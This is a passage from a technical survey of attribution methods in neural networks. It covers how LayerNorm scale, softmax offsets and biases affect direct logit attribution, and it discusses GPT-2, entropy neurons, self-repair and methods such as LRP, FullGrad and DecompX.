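Baroni and colleagues made that measurement in GPT-2 Small. Using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed each attention head's DLA and direct effect for the logit of the correct next token. To get the direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and normalized again. They then divided the average absolute difference between the DLA and the direct effect by the average absolute direct effect.

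The result was 49% (95% interval 30% to 66%), so the typical error was about half the size of the typical effect. This is much larger than Chlenski and colleagues' figures, but the two studies used different models, changes and reference quantities. The target probably matters too, because Baroni and colleagues used a single logit and the rescaling term grows with the logit.

The 49% figure pools all heads and tokens, so it does not measure how often DLA gets the sign of an effect wrong or ranks heads in the wrong order. The ranking could still be correct if the rescaling term were similar for every head, but it could be badly wrong if a few heads had most of the error. Because the interval is wide, the figure is also a poor correction factor for any particular head.

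The same measurement was repeated on two fine-tuned versions of the model. The error was 58% when fine-tuning kept LayerNorm and exactly 0% when it removed LayerNorm, so fine-tuning itself does not explain the improvement. The zero follows from the algebra, since ρ′ equals ρ when the scale is constant and the rescaling term disappears.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

To remove the normalization, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over the training batch. Replacing them all at once ruined the model's performance, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between, starting with the layers before the MLPs and ending with the final normalization. They also penalized differences in scale between token positions, which kept training stable in the larger models. The process took 300 steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for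 GPT-2 XL.

The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on text from The Pile, a large public dataset, excluding sequences with characters absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
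| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the original models. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the models that kept LayerNorm. On the unfiltered dataset, a small number of sequences raised the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. One likely reason is that a fixed scale cannot shrink the logits when an unusual input gives the residual stream a very large norm.

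The first version of this work concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. The version published in 2026 as *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* limits the claim to GPT-2 models and concludes that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, given the failure on unusual text and the small size of the models.

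An attribution that is exact for the modified model also may not describe the original model. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Fine-tuning therefore changed both the normalization and some of the constant vectors described in the previous section.

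Removing LayerNorm did not help with attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Normalization had seemed a likely cause of this method's errors because the gradient is zero in the direction of the stream, as in the two-vector example. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects on 480 prompts in which the model had to choose between names, and the errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it. Other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the MLP layers, must therefore cause most of the errors.

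### Neurons that act through the scale

Real models have a close counterpart to the example's vector b, which lowers the logit despite having no component along the readout direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. These neurons can add long vectors to the residual stream that barely change any token's logit directly.

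This is possible because the unembedding matrix maps vectors along some directions to almost zero. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, these are roughly the last dozen of the matrix's singular directions. Entropy neurons point almost entirely along them. They lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number, and all the logits that depend on the input shrink by the same factor. The probabilities become more even, which raises the entropy, but the order of the tokens hardly changes.

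Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting one neuron at a time to its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its denominator held at the original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were about the same. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the denominator was fixed. (They call this fixed-denominator change the "direct effect", whereas here that term refers to a removal with the scale recomputed.)

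DLA would give such a neuron a contribution close to zero for every token, even though the neuron changes how confident the model is. The same kind of neuron appeared in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA2 families, with up to seven billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues identified three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Setting their activations to their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm also lowered the average entropy of the model's predictions from 2.86 to 2.53, making the model more confident, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

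Attributions to learned dictionary features have the same limitation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a few features in Gemma 2 2B that lie largely in directions the unembedding maps close to zero. Removing one of them changed the output entropy far more than removing randomly chosen features did, and freezing the RMSNorm scale greatly reduced this change. Other features in the same directions had almost no effect, so direction alone does not show that a feature regulates confidence.

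Some neurons selected as entropy neurons also change the model's answers. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, for example that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then asked them to complete the same sentence. They set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average values. Of the answers that had matched neither the model's knowledge nor the false statement, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Only 0.4% of the answers that came from the model's own knowledge switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

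A change of scale alone cannot explain all such switches. It multiplies the input-dependent part of every logit by the same positive factor, so it can change the top token only if the logits also include a constant k that is not rescaled. Llama-3-8B has no such constant, yet Tighidet and colleagues found a similar shift there. The neurons they selected in that model must therefore also have made small direct contributions to the logits, which DLA would detect.

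### Apparent self-repair

Because of the scale, removing a component can also have a smaller effect than its attribution. Removing a head often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head's DLA. Researchers call this self-repair because other parts of the network seem to make up for the loss. For example, if a head's DLA is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

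*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that part of this effect requires no response from any other head or MLP layer. If removing a head shortens the residual stream vector, the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining contributions. The rescaling term above describes this amplification.

They examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on one million tokens of text and kept the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. They disabled the head in three ways and counted how often the scale became smaller:

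| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The ordering makes sense because setting the output to zero removes the vector's length without replacing it, whereas an output from unrelated text adds some length. In this model, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer, and all self-repair for such a head must come from the scale. For one of these heads, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though DLA gave the head a positive contribution.

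For heads in earlier layers, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in the contributions of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the remaining self-repair to the scale. This remainder averaged around 30% of a head's DLA across many layers. The figure is rough because they calculated it token by token and limited each value to between 0 and 100%, which raises the average by turning negative values into zero. They also used only the tokens on which the head contributed most. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

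This selection may explain why the scale nearly always offset the loss here but did so in only half of Chlenski and colleagues' cases. On a token where a head strongly supports the correct answer, other components probably support it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output then shortens the stream. Deleting a sentence from the prompt has no such consistent effect on the stream's length.

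Rushing and Nanda recommend that researchers either avoid setting outputs to zero or freeze LayerNorm during the experiment. Freezing is better for finding out whether later layers respond to the loss of a head, because it removes the rescaling that would occur even if they did not respond. But that rescaling is part of how the loss affects the model's predictions, so LayerNorm should not be frozen when measuring that effect.

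### Following the scale from layer to layer

In their work on video classifiers, Trędowicz and colleagues try to account for the scale while keeping an exact sum. Their method, READ, starts from the gradient in the two-vector example, which is the part of the readout direction at right angles to the stream. This discards the part parallel to the stream, which is 32% to 44% of the readout direction in their models. It would be 60% in the two-vector example, because the cosine between (1, 0) and (3, 4) is 0.6.

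A gradient at the final stream is accurate only for small changes, however, and the layers' outputs are not small. The median block in these classifiers moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. READ therefore uses a different direction for each block. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the stream before the block to the stream after it. The dot product of this average with the block's output equals the change in the normalized logit that the block causes:

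contribution of block l = g(stream after l) − g(stream before l)

where g normalizes a stream and projects it onto the class's direction. When one adds the blocks, all the intermediate values cancel, and the total is g(final stream) − g(embedding). In their numerical check, the median relative error was below one in a million. Projecting each block onto the gradient at the final stream instead gave a total of only 24% to 35% of the plain sum. With the embedding included, that total would be zero.

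READ's remainder term is the logit that the embedding would produce by itself, plus any constant k. The contributions also depend on the order of the layers. In the two-vector example, if a were the embedding and b the output of a later block, b's contribution would be −0.4 and the remainder would be 1. If b were the embedding and a the later output, a's contribution would be 0.6 and the remainder would be 0. The layers of a transformer or a video classifier have a fixed order, so the rule is well defined, but a component's position alone may change its contribution.

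Trędowicz and colleagues also tested whether the choice of direction produces better explanations. They took 2,000 clips from each of two datasets and ranked each clip's parts by contribution. In one test they restored the highest-ranked parts first, and in another they removed them first. They then measured the gap between the resulting scores, where a larger gap indicates a better explanation.

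| Direction | Something-Something, whole frames | Something-Something, all patches | Kinetics, whole frames | Kinetics, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights, as with a frozen scale | 0.156 | 0.373 | 0.130 | 0.414 |
| Gradient at the final stream | 0.151 | 0.384 | 0.144 | 0.439 |
| Path-averaged gradient | 0.154 | 0.390 | 0.144 | 0.452 |

The path-averaged direction did best at ranking individual patches, but it beat the classifier's own weights by less than 0.04 in each case. For whole frames, it was slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on the other. Accounting for the scale therefore helped a little in these models. The test does not show which method is best for attributing a language model's logit, because it concerns parts of a video rather than attention heads and every row went through the same additional processing.

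### When to freeze the scale

These methods disagree because they answer different questions.

| Question | Method | What the contributions sum to |
|---|---|---|
| How is this logit made up? | Frozen scale (DLA) | the logit minus k |
| What would the logit be if this component were missing from the final stream? | Removal, with the scale recomputed | no fixed total |
| What would a small increase in this component do? | Gradient times vector | zero |
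| How did each layer change the normalized logit? | Path-averaged gradient | the logit minus k and the embedding's own logit |

The frozen scale has clear advantages for the first question. The sum is exact, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how to divide ρ between components. On any one input, every contribution has the same positive factor 1/ρ, so the value of ρ doesn't affect the order of the components or the ratios between them. An analyst who only wants to know which heads point towards a token can ignore the scale.

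This advantage does not extend to comparisons between inputs. A head that adds the same vector on two prompts has a smaller DLA on the prompt whose residual stream has the larger norm. Dividing each contribution by the logit (without k) removes the factor 1/ρ, but the result is unstable when the logit is close to zero.

Freezing is also less safe when applied to the whole network. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) treated LayerNorm as linear throughout a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, which let them trace any logit back to features in earlier layers. But this omits the effect of those features on the scale of every normalization layer along the way, and Baroni and colleagues measured only the final one.

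Freezing the normalization scale is hardest to justify for causal questions. Direct logit attribution (DLA) misses almost all of the effect of entropy neurons, and it can assign a positive contribution to a head whose removal would raise the logit.

Trędowicz and colleagues argue against crediting a component that only lengthens the stream. Their argument works for one component at a time but fails for all of them together. Suppose the stream (3, 4) is the sum of two copies of the vector (1.5, 2). Removing either copy leaves the stream's direction unchanged, so each has a direct effect of zero. If neither gets any credit, the logit of 0.6 is unexplained. Freezing the scale gives each copy 0.3, which is a sensible breakdown of the logit but a poor prediction of the effect of removing one copy.

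Analysts can use both DLA and the direct effect. After recording the component vectors, they can compute the direct effect without running the model again, because the removal affects only the final normalization and the unembedding. A chart could show each component's DLA next to its rescaling term. The DLA values would still sum to the logit minus k, and large rescaling terms would identify the components whose DLA is misleading.

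## The softmax constant and offsets shared by all logits

DLA explains a logit, but a language model's predictions are the probabilities that the softmax produces:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σs exp(z(s))

where z(t) is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If every logit rises by the same number m, the numerator and the denominator both grow by the factor exp(m), and the probabilities stay the same. This property is called shift invariance. A component that adds 2 to every logit therefore has a DLA of 2 for the answer token, although it changes no probability. It also has a DLA of 2 for every wrong answer.

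### How arbitrary a single logit is

Suppose an analyst subtracts the same vector v from every token's column in the unembedding matrix. Every logit falls by the same amount, the dot product of v with the normalized residual stream, so the predictions don't change, but the DLA of almost every component does. If v is the answer token's column, every component has a DLA of exactly zero for the answer. As with folding, both versions satisfy completeness, so it can't be used to choose between them.

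Training does not determine the shared offset either. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of the training loss with respect to this offset is zero, even when the offset depends on the input. Lerma and Lucas modified VGG19, an image classifier, by adding ten times the summed activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer to every class's logit. The class probabilities stayed the same. They then applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting a layer's activations with the gradients of an output. Heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

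That offset was deliberate, but GPT-2 has a large one without modification. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup*, the logit of its predicted token is typically around −100. This is a problem for AttnLRP, which passes credit backward through the layers so that the shares roughly sum to the target. With the raw logit as the target, the shares had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples, and the heatmaps were inverted. The faithfulness test removed input tokens in order of attribution and checked whether the answer's probability fell faster when the highest-ranked tokens were removed first. With the raw logit, AttnLRP passed on 6% of examples, far below the 50% or so expected from a random ranking. After the average logit was subtracted, it passed on 99%.

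Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from shift invariance that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". They hypothesize that heatmaps based on logits often look sensible because a logit acts as an unnormalized log-density, which measures how typical the input is of a class. They trained an 18-layer classifier with a penalty that brought this implied density closer to that of the real data. Its logit gradients became more structured and explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. On this view, a shared offset can carry information about how typical the input is overall, but it can't explain why the model preferred one class to another.

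### Why log-probabilities do not split

Recall that a token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens:

log p(t) = z(t) − log Z, where Z = Σs exp(z(s))

With a frozen scale, the logit z(t) is a sum over components, but log Z is not, because each token's total logit is exponentiated before the sum over tokens. The effect of one component on log Z therefore depends on the other components' contributions.

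A small example shows this. The TransformerLens documentation discusses the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and three components produce the logits:

| Component | Mary | John | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Component A favours names over other words, B favours Mary over John, and C is a shared offset. A raises log Z by 2.62 if it is added first and by 2.74 if it is added after B, and there is no reason to prefer either figure as A's share of log Z. Only C has an unambiguous share, because it always raises log Z by 2, which cancels its contribution to the logit.

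The table below attributes the same prediction using six targets and methods:

| Target | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Mary | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Mary minus John | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mary minus "the" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mary minus the average logit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Log-probability, Shapley values | 0.323 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.956 |
| Log-probability, integrated gradients | 0.358 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.956 |

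The top component is B when the comparison is with John and A when it is with "the". Both rows are correct because they explain different choices. In the raw logit, C ranks second, ahead of B, the only component that distinguishes the two names.

The last two rows divide among the components the rise in log-probability from −1.099, when every component is zero and all three tokens are equally likely, to −0.143. The two methods give the same total but different shares because they divide log Z differently. Both leave the starting value of −1.099 in the remainder term.

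### Choosing a comparison token

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels log Z and any offset shared by all logits, but not constants that differ between tokens, such as the word-frequency term in GPT-2's output bias. Chlenski and colleagues point out that this is useful for closed models, because many providers reveal log-probabilities for only a few top tokens. Those are not enough to recover log Z or any raw logit, but they are enough to compute a difference.

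Using a logit difference requires choosing which tokens to compare. TransformerLens calls this choice "both important and difficult" and suggests also looking at a component's effect on all tokens. For tasks with three or four possible answers, Chlenski and colleagues use every pairwise difference instead of choosing one. *Every Component Is a Lookup* compares groups of tokens. For prompts in which something lasted from one year to a later one, its target is the average logit of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. The contributions still sum exactly to this target, but the average gives unlikely years as much weight as likely ones.

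In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations on real benchmark failures of small Qwen3 models. They located the first wrong token in each response and looked for an alternative that would have returned the model to a correct path. They then used AttnLRP to attribute the logit difference between the two tokens to the input tokens. In one case, a user had forbidden commas, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote one where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

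The effect of the comparison token was tested by trying three alternatives for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens with the largest positive contributions stayed in the top ten. This suggests that the set of main contributors is fairly stable, but the sample is small, and the measure ignores order, so it can't show whether the top token changed.

Often there was no suitable comparison token at all:

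| Benchmark | Failures excluded for lack of a comparison token | Failures kept for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 36.8% | 19.6% |

The strict criterion is part of the reason, since a weak model may fail even when given the right token. Still, the findings cover only a minority of failures, selected because one token made the difference.

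### Comparing with the average token

Centring avoids the choice by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. This is the same as subtracting the average unembedding column from every column, so the contributions still sum to the centred logit. Some interpretability software does this automatically when it loads a model.

Rushing and Nanda centred the logits in their study of self-repair. They note that this prevented them from measuring self-repair that adds the same constant to every logit. This is a minor limitation, because such a change would not affect the model's predictions.

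A more serious problem is that the average gives every token equal weight, even though most of a real vocabulary could not plausibly come next. If the example had thousands of tokens like "the", the centred contributions would approach 3 for A and 1 for B, almost the same as in the comparison with "the". B would then look less important than A, even though B decides between the two plausible candidates.

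A centred contribution does not always measure how much a component raises a token's probability, although *Every Component Is a Lookup* describes it that way. In a large vocabulary, a component that adds 1 to Mary's logit, 5 to John's and nothing to any other token's has a centred contribution of about 1 for Mary, but it makes Mary less likely.

### Probabilities and log-odds as targets

The gradient of a log-probability is a weighted sum of comparisons with every other token:

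∇log p(t) = Σs p(s)·(∇z(t) − ∇z(s)), summed over s ≠ t

The weights are the competitors' probabilities, so likely competitors count most. In the example, "John" has a weight of 0.117 and "the" has 0.016. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the same result for Grad-CAM heatmaps of a probability, except for an extra factor of p(t). In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, the heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog, but the heatmap for the probability does not, because it subtracts the dog's heatmap.

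The weights add up to 1 − p(t), so the gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. Cai shows an image that a classifier labels as an axolotl with probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit heatmap highlights the animal, but the probability heatmap does not.

Cai keeps the gradient from vanishing by explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability. However, adding m to every logit also raises this sum by m, so an offset like the one in the altered VGG19 could distort these heatmaps too.

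The log-odds of a token against all others, log(p(t) / (1 − p(t))), offer another way to deal with confidence. Unlike the log-odds between two tokens, they are not linear in the logits, so they have no exact additive split. But they are shift-invariant, and their gradient is the log-probability's gradient divided by 1 − p(t), so the weights on the other tokens add up to 1 however confident the model is.

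For a single prediction, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and these log-odds differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the components in the same order unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compared heatmaps for probabilities and log-probabilities in an example image. The difference was barely visible with Grad-CAM, but noticeable with a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, because the factor changes from one point on the path to the next.

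The factor also matters when a method combines many predicted tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies how to trace a model's output back to its training documents. The usual cross-entropy gradient (the gradient of the negative log-probability) suppressed the signal from the most informative tokens. Selecting the top tokens raised recall to 0.30 with this gradient, and switching to log-odds made the important tokens stand out more. The factor may explain why, since at a probability of 0.99 the log-odds gradient is 100 times as large as the log-probability gradient.

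There is no agreement on which target works best for images. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods like Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish, and probabilities for path methods like integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the opposite, with the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities and path methods doing better on logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. Lerma and Lucas rely mainly on mathematical arguments, so the benchmark is better evidence of typical performance. But even where logits perform well on average, a shared offset can still affect their attributions in a particular model.

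For a whole response, an analyst would need a comparison token at every position. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares two prompts instead. It scores the same stored response after the original prompt and after a version in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the prompt tokens under study. It then divides the difference in score among those tokens. The score depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens, so an offset shared by all logits does not change the total. The explanation does not require a comparison token, but it depends on how the model responds to a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens, a kind of input it may rarely have seen in training.

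## Biases inside the network when credit is passed back to the input

The choice of target determines what an attribution should add up to. To explain that target in terms of pixels or words, a method has to pass credit back through every layer. Direct logit attribution deals only with constants that reach the residual stream, but a method that goes back to the input also has to deal with the biases inside each layer, which can determine whether a neuron is active.

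### The full-gradient identity

Take a network of linear layers and ReLUs with no biases. Doubling its input doubles every value inside it, because doubling changes no signs and so switches no ReLU on or off. The same holds for any positive factor k:

f(kx) = k·f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k to 1 gives

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

Gradient times input therefore sums exactly to the output of such a network, with no baseline and no remainder term.

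Srinivas and Fleuret extend this result to networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The extra inputs then receive contributions like any others:

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + Σ b·∂f/∂b

The sum runs over every bias in the network, so the amount missing from gradient times input is exactly Σ b·∂f/∂b.

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021) derive the same identity differently in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or replaces it with zero, so a layer of ReLUs is equivalent to multiplication by a matrix of ones and zeros. The network's output is then the input multiplied by all the network's matrices, plus each bias multiplied by the matrices that come after it.

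The function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from the opening section, has an inner bias of 1 before the ReLU and an outer bias of 1 after it. It equals x for x ≤ 1 and stays at 1 for larger x.

| x | Input | Inner bias | Outer bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 2, the ReLU blocks both the input and the inner bias, so the outer bias gets the whole output of 1. At x = 0.5, the ReLU is active and the two biases cancel, so the input gets the whole output. The attribution changes abruptly at x = 1. Moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.01 but lowers the input's contribution from 0.99 to 0.

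This function can also be written as x − ReLU(x − 1), which has a single bias of −1 inside the ReLU. At x = 2, that bias contributes 1 and the input again contributes 0. The function determines the biases' total contribution, which must equal f(x) − ∇f(x)·x, but not how that total is divided among them. The same was true of folding in an attention layer.

The total also depends on where the input scale has its zero. At x = 1, the function 2x + 3 gives 2 to the input and 3 to the bias. If a programmer adds 10 to every stored input and adjusts the bias to keep the outputs the same, the function becomes 2x − 17, and the same case gives 22 to the input and −17 to the bias. Kindermans and colleagues raised this kind of problem in 2017, and *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) discusses it as a reason to include biases in explanations. Listing the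 bias makes the attributions sum to the output in both versions, but the input's share still differs.

### Implicit biases

Many of the constants in an image network are not stored as bias parameters. After training, batch normalization uses a fixed mean μ and a fixed standard deviation σ for each neuron or channel, so its effect on a value h is

output = (γ/σ)·h + (β − γμ/σ)

The first part is an ordinary weight, and the second is a constant. With γ = 2, σ = 0.5, μ = 3 and β = 1, the layer multiplies h by 4 and subtracts 11. Code that collected only β would record a bias of 1 and miss the −12. Ruiz and colleagues merge the layer into the convolution before it, which turns both parts into explicit weights and biases. Srinivas and Fleuret found that such implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

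Smooth activation functions produce another kind of implicit bias. At any point z, one can replace a smooth function s by its tangent:

s(z) = s′(z)·z + c

The constant c is the activation function's output minus its slope times z. It is zero for ReLU because every tangent to ReLU passes through the origin, though ReLU has no tangent at z = 0. It is usually not zero for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. At z = 1, GELU outputs 0.841 and its slope is 1.083, so c is −0.242. This constant changes with z, unlike the one from batch normalization.

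Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as any quantity that the input gradient does not account for. The identity then holds for every differentiable network, but only because its last term is defined as whatever is missing. In a ReLU network, by contrast, each bias term corresponds to a parameter that one can find and change.

### Passing a bias back through one neuron

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and divides it backward, layer by layer. It calls the amount that reaches a neuron its relevance, and it divides this among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

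share of input i = zi / (Σ zi + b) · R

Here zi is the input's activation times its weight, b is the neuron's bias and R is the neuron's relevance. The conservation rule requires total relevance to stay the same from one layer to the next. If the denominator includes a nonzero b, the inputs' shares do not add up to R, and the bias receives the difference. Leaving b out makes the shares add up to R.

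Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 2 and 1 and its bias is −1, so its value and relevance are both 2. In a second neuron, the inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 and the bias is 1, so the value and relevance are both 1.1.

| Rule | Inputs 2 and 1, bias −1 | Inputs 3 and −2.9, bias 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias kept in the denominator | 2 and 1; bias absorbs −1 | 3 and −2.9; bias absorbs 1 |
| Bias left out of the denominator | 1.33 and 0.67 | 33 and −31.9 |
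| Bias split equally | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3.5 and −2.4 |
| Bias split by absolute size of contribution | 1.33 and 0.67 | 3.51 and −2.41 |

The first rule gives the same shares as gradient times input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) note in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that this is true of LRP in ReLU networks generally, as long as the formula has no added term for numerical stability. The bias absorbs b·∂f/∂b, its term in the full-gradient identity. For the first neuron, a heatmap of only the inputs would add up to 3, although the neuron's value is 2.

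The other rules conserve relevance, but each has a drawback. Leaving the bias out of the denominator preserves the ratio between the inputs' shares, but it produces huge shares of opposite sign when the contributions nearly cancel. It also fails when the inputs contribute nothing and the neuron is active only because of its bias, since the denominator is then zero. Splitting the bias equally among the inputs avoids both problems, but it gives part of the bias even to an input with a weight of zero.

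Splitting the bias in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution keeps the shares moderate and gives nothing to an input that contributes nothing. For the first neuron, this gives the same result as leaving the bias out, because both contributions are positive. The rule still needs a fallback for when all contributions are zero.

Wang and colleagues (2019) apply splitting to a whole network. Their method, bias back-propagation, starts at the output layer, divides each layer's bias among that layer's inputs, and combines these shares with the bias of the layer below. No constant is left over at the pixels, so the resulting map accounts for the full score. However, part of each pixel's share depends on the splitting rule, which the function does not determine.

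### How FullGrad turns biases into an image

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases separate. They prove that a single score per input cannot, in general, both account for the output and depend only on the local linear function. Their full-gradient representation avoids this limit by also scoring every bias.

A list of scores for thousands of neurons is hard to read, so FullGrad combines them into one heatmap. This works for convolutional networks because a convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of a grid. Multiplying the bias by the gradient at each position gives a small map for each channel. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each map, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the map to the size of the image and adds all the maps together, along with a map for gradient times input.

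Each of these steps breaks the exact sum or hides part of it. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. Rescaling makes a channel whose largest contribution is 0.01 look as strong as one whose largest contribution is 5. Biases in fully connected layers have no position in the image, so the heatmap leaves them out. The maps would sum to the network's output if they were left unprocessed and those biases were included.

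The best way to turn an exact list of contributions into a picture depends on the test. In one experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret tried to change images of an 8 into images of a 3 by removing the pixels that supported 8 and counted against 3. FullGrad did better there without absolute values. On their two main tests, which used photographs, dropping the absolute values and rescaling made it worse.

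### Biases in token decompositions

Several methods for language models split each internal vector into one vector per input token and carry these vectors forward through the layers. Residual connections cause no difficulty because they only add vectors, but the methods must choose how to handle each bias and activation function.

*DecompX* implements two options for biases. NoBias drops them, so the tokens' shares do not sum to the model's logits. AbsDot splits them by absolute dot product, as mentioned in the opening section. For vectors with one entry, this is the last rule in the table above. For longer vectors, AbsDot adds a multiple of the same bias vector to every token vector whose dot product with the bias is not zero, which can change the token vector's direction as well as its length. Two tokens whose dot products with the bias are equal in size but opposite in sign receive the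 same amount of it.

The rationale for AbsDot is that a bias most affects vectors that are long and well aligned with it. Cosine similarity alone could give a large share of the bias to a vector of almost no length, such as that of a padding token. This argument reasonably supports AbsDot as a convention, but it does not show that a token caused any part of the bias.

For the activation function, *DecompX* replaces the curve by a straight line from the origin to the neuron's actual value. This line has slope s(z)/z, so it leaves no implicit bias. Suppose a GELU neuron receives 3 from one token and −2 from another. The two available lines divide its output of 0.841 as follows:

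| Line | First token | Second token | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 |
| Line through the origin | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 |

Both rows sum to 0.841. The tangent gives the effect of a small change in either token's contribution, whereas the line through the origin gives a complete split without a constant.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, apply integrated gradients to the activation function with a baseline of zero. Because the neuron depends only on the sum of its inputs, this method also multiplies each contribution by s(z)/z, as in the second row. They write a layer's output as one vector per token plus a bias vector and measure each token's influence by the length of its vector. The bias vector remains in the equation but does not appear in the resulting map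 of token-to-token influence.

Oh and Schuler (2023) use the tangent. Its constant goes into a running bias term, according to Mickus and Vázquez, who adapted the method for translation models. An attention layer adds its value and output biases to this term and mixes in the bias terms of earlier positions. A feed-forward layer multiplies the term by the same local slopes as the token vectors, then adds its own biases and the tangent's constant. This keeps the sum exact and the constants visible. The final bias term depends on the input because the attention weights and local slopes do.

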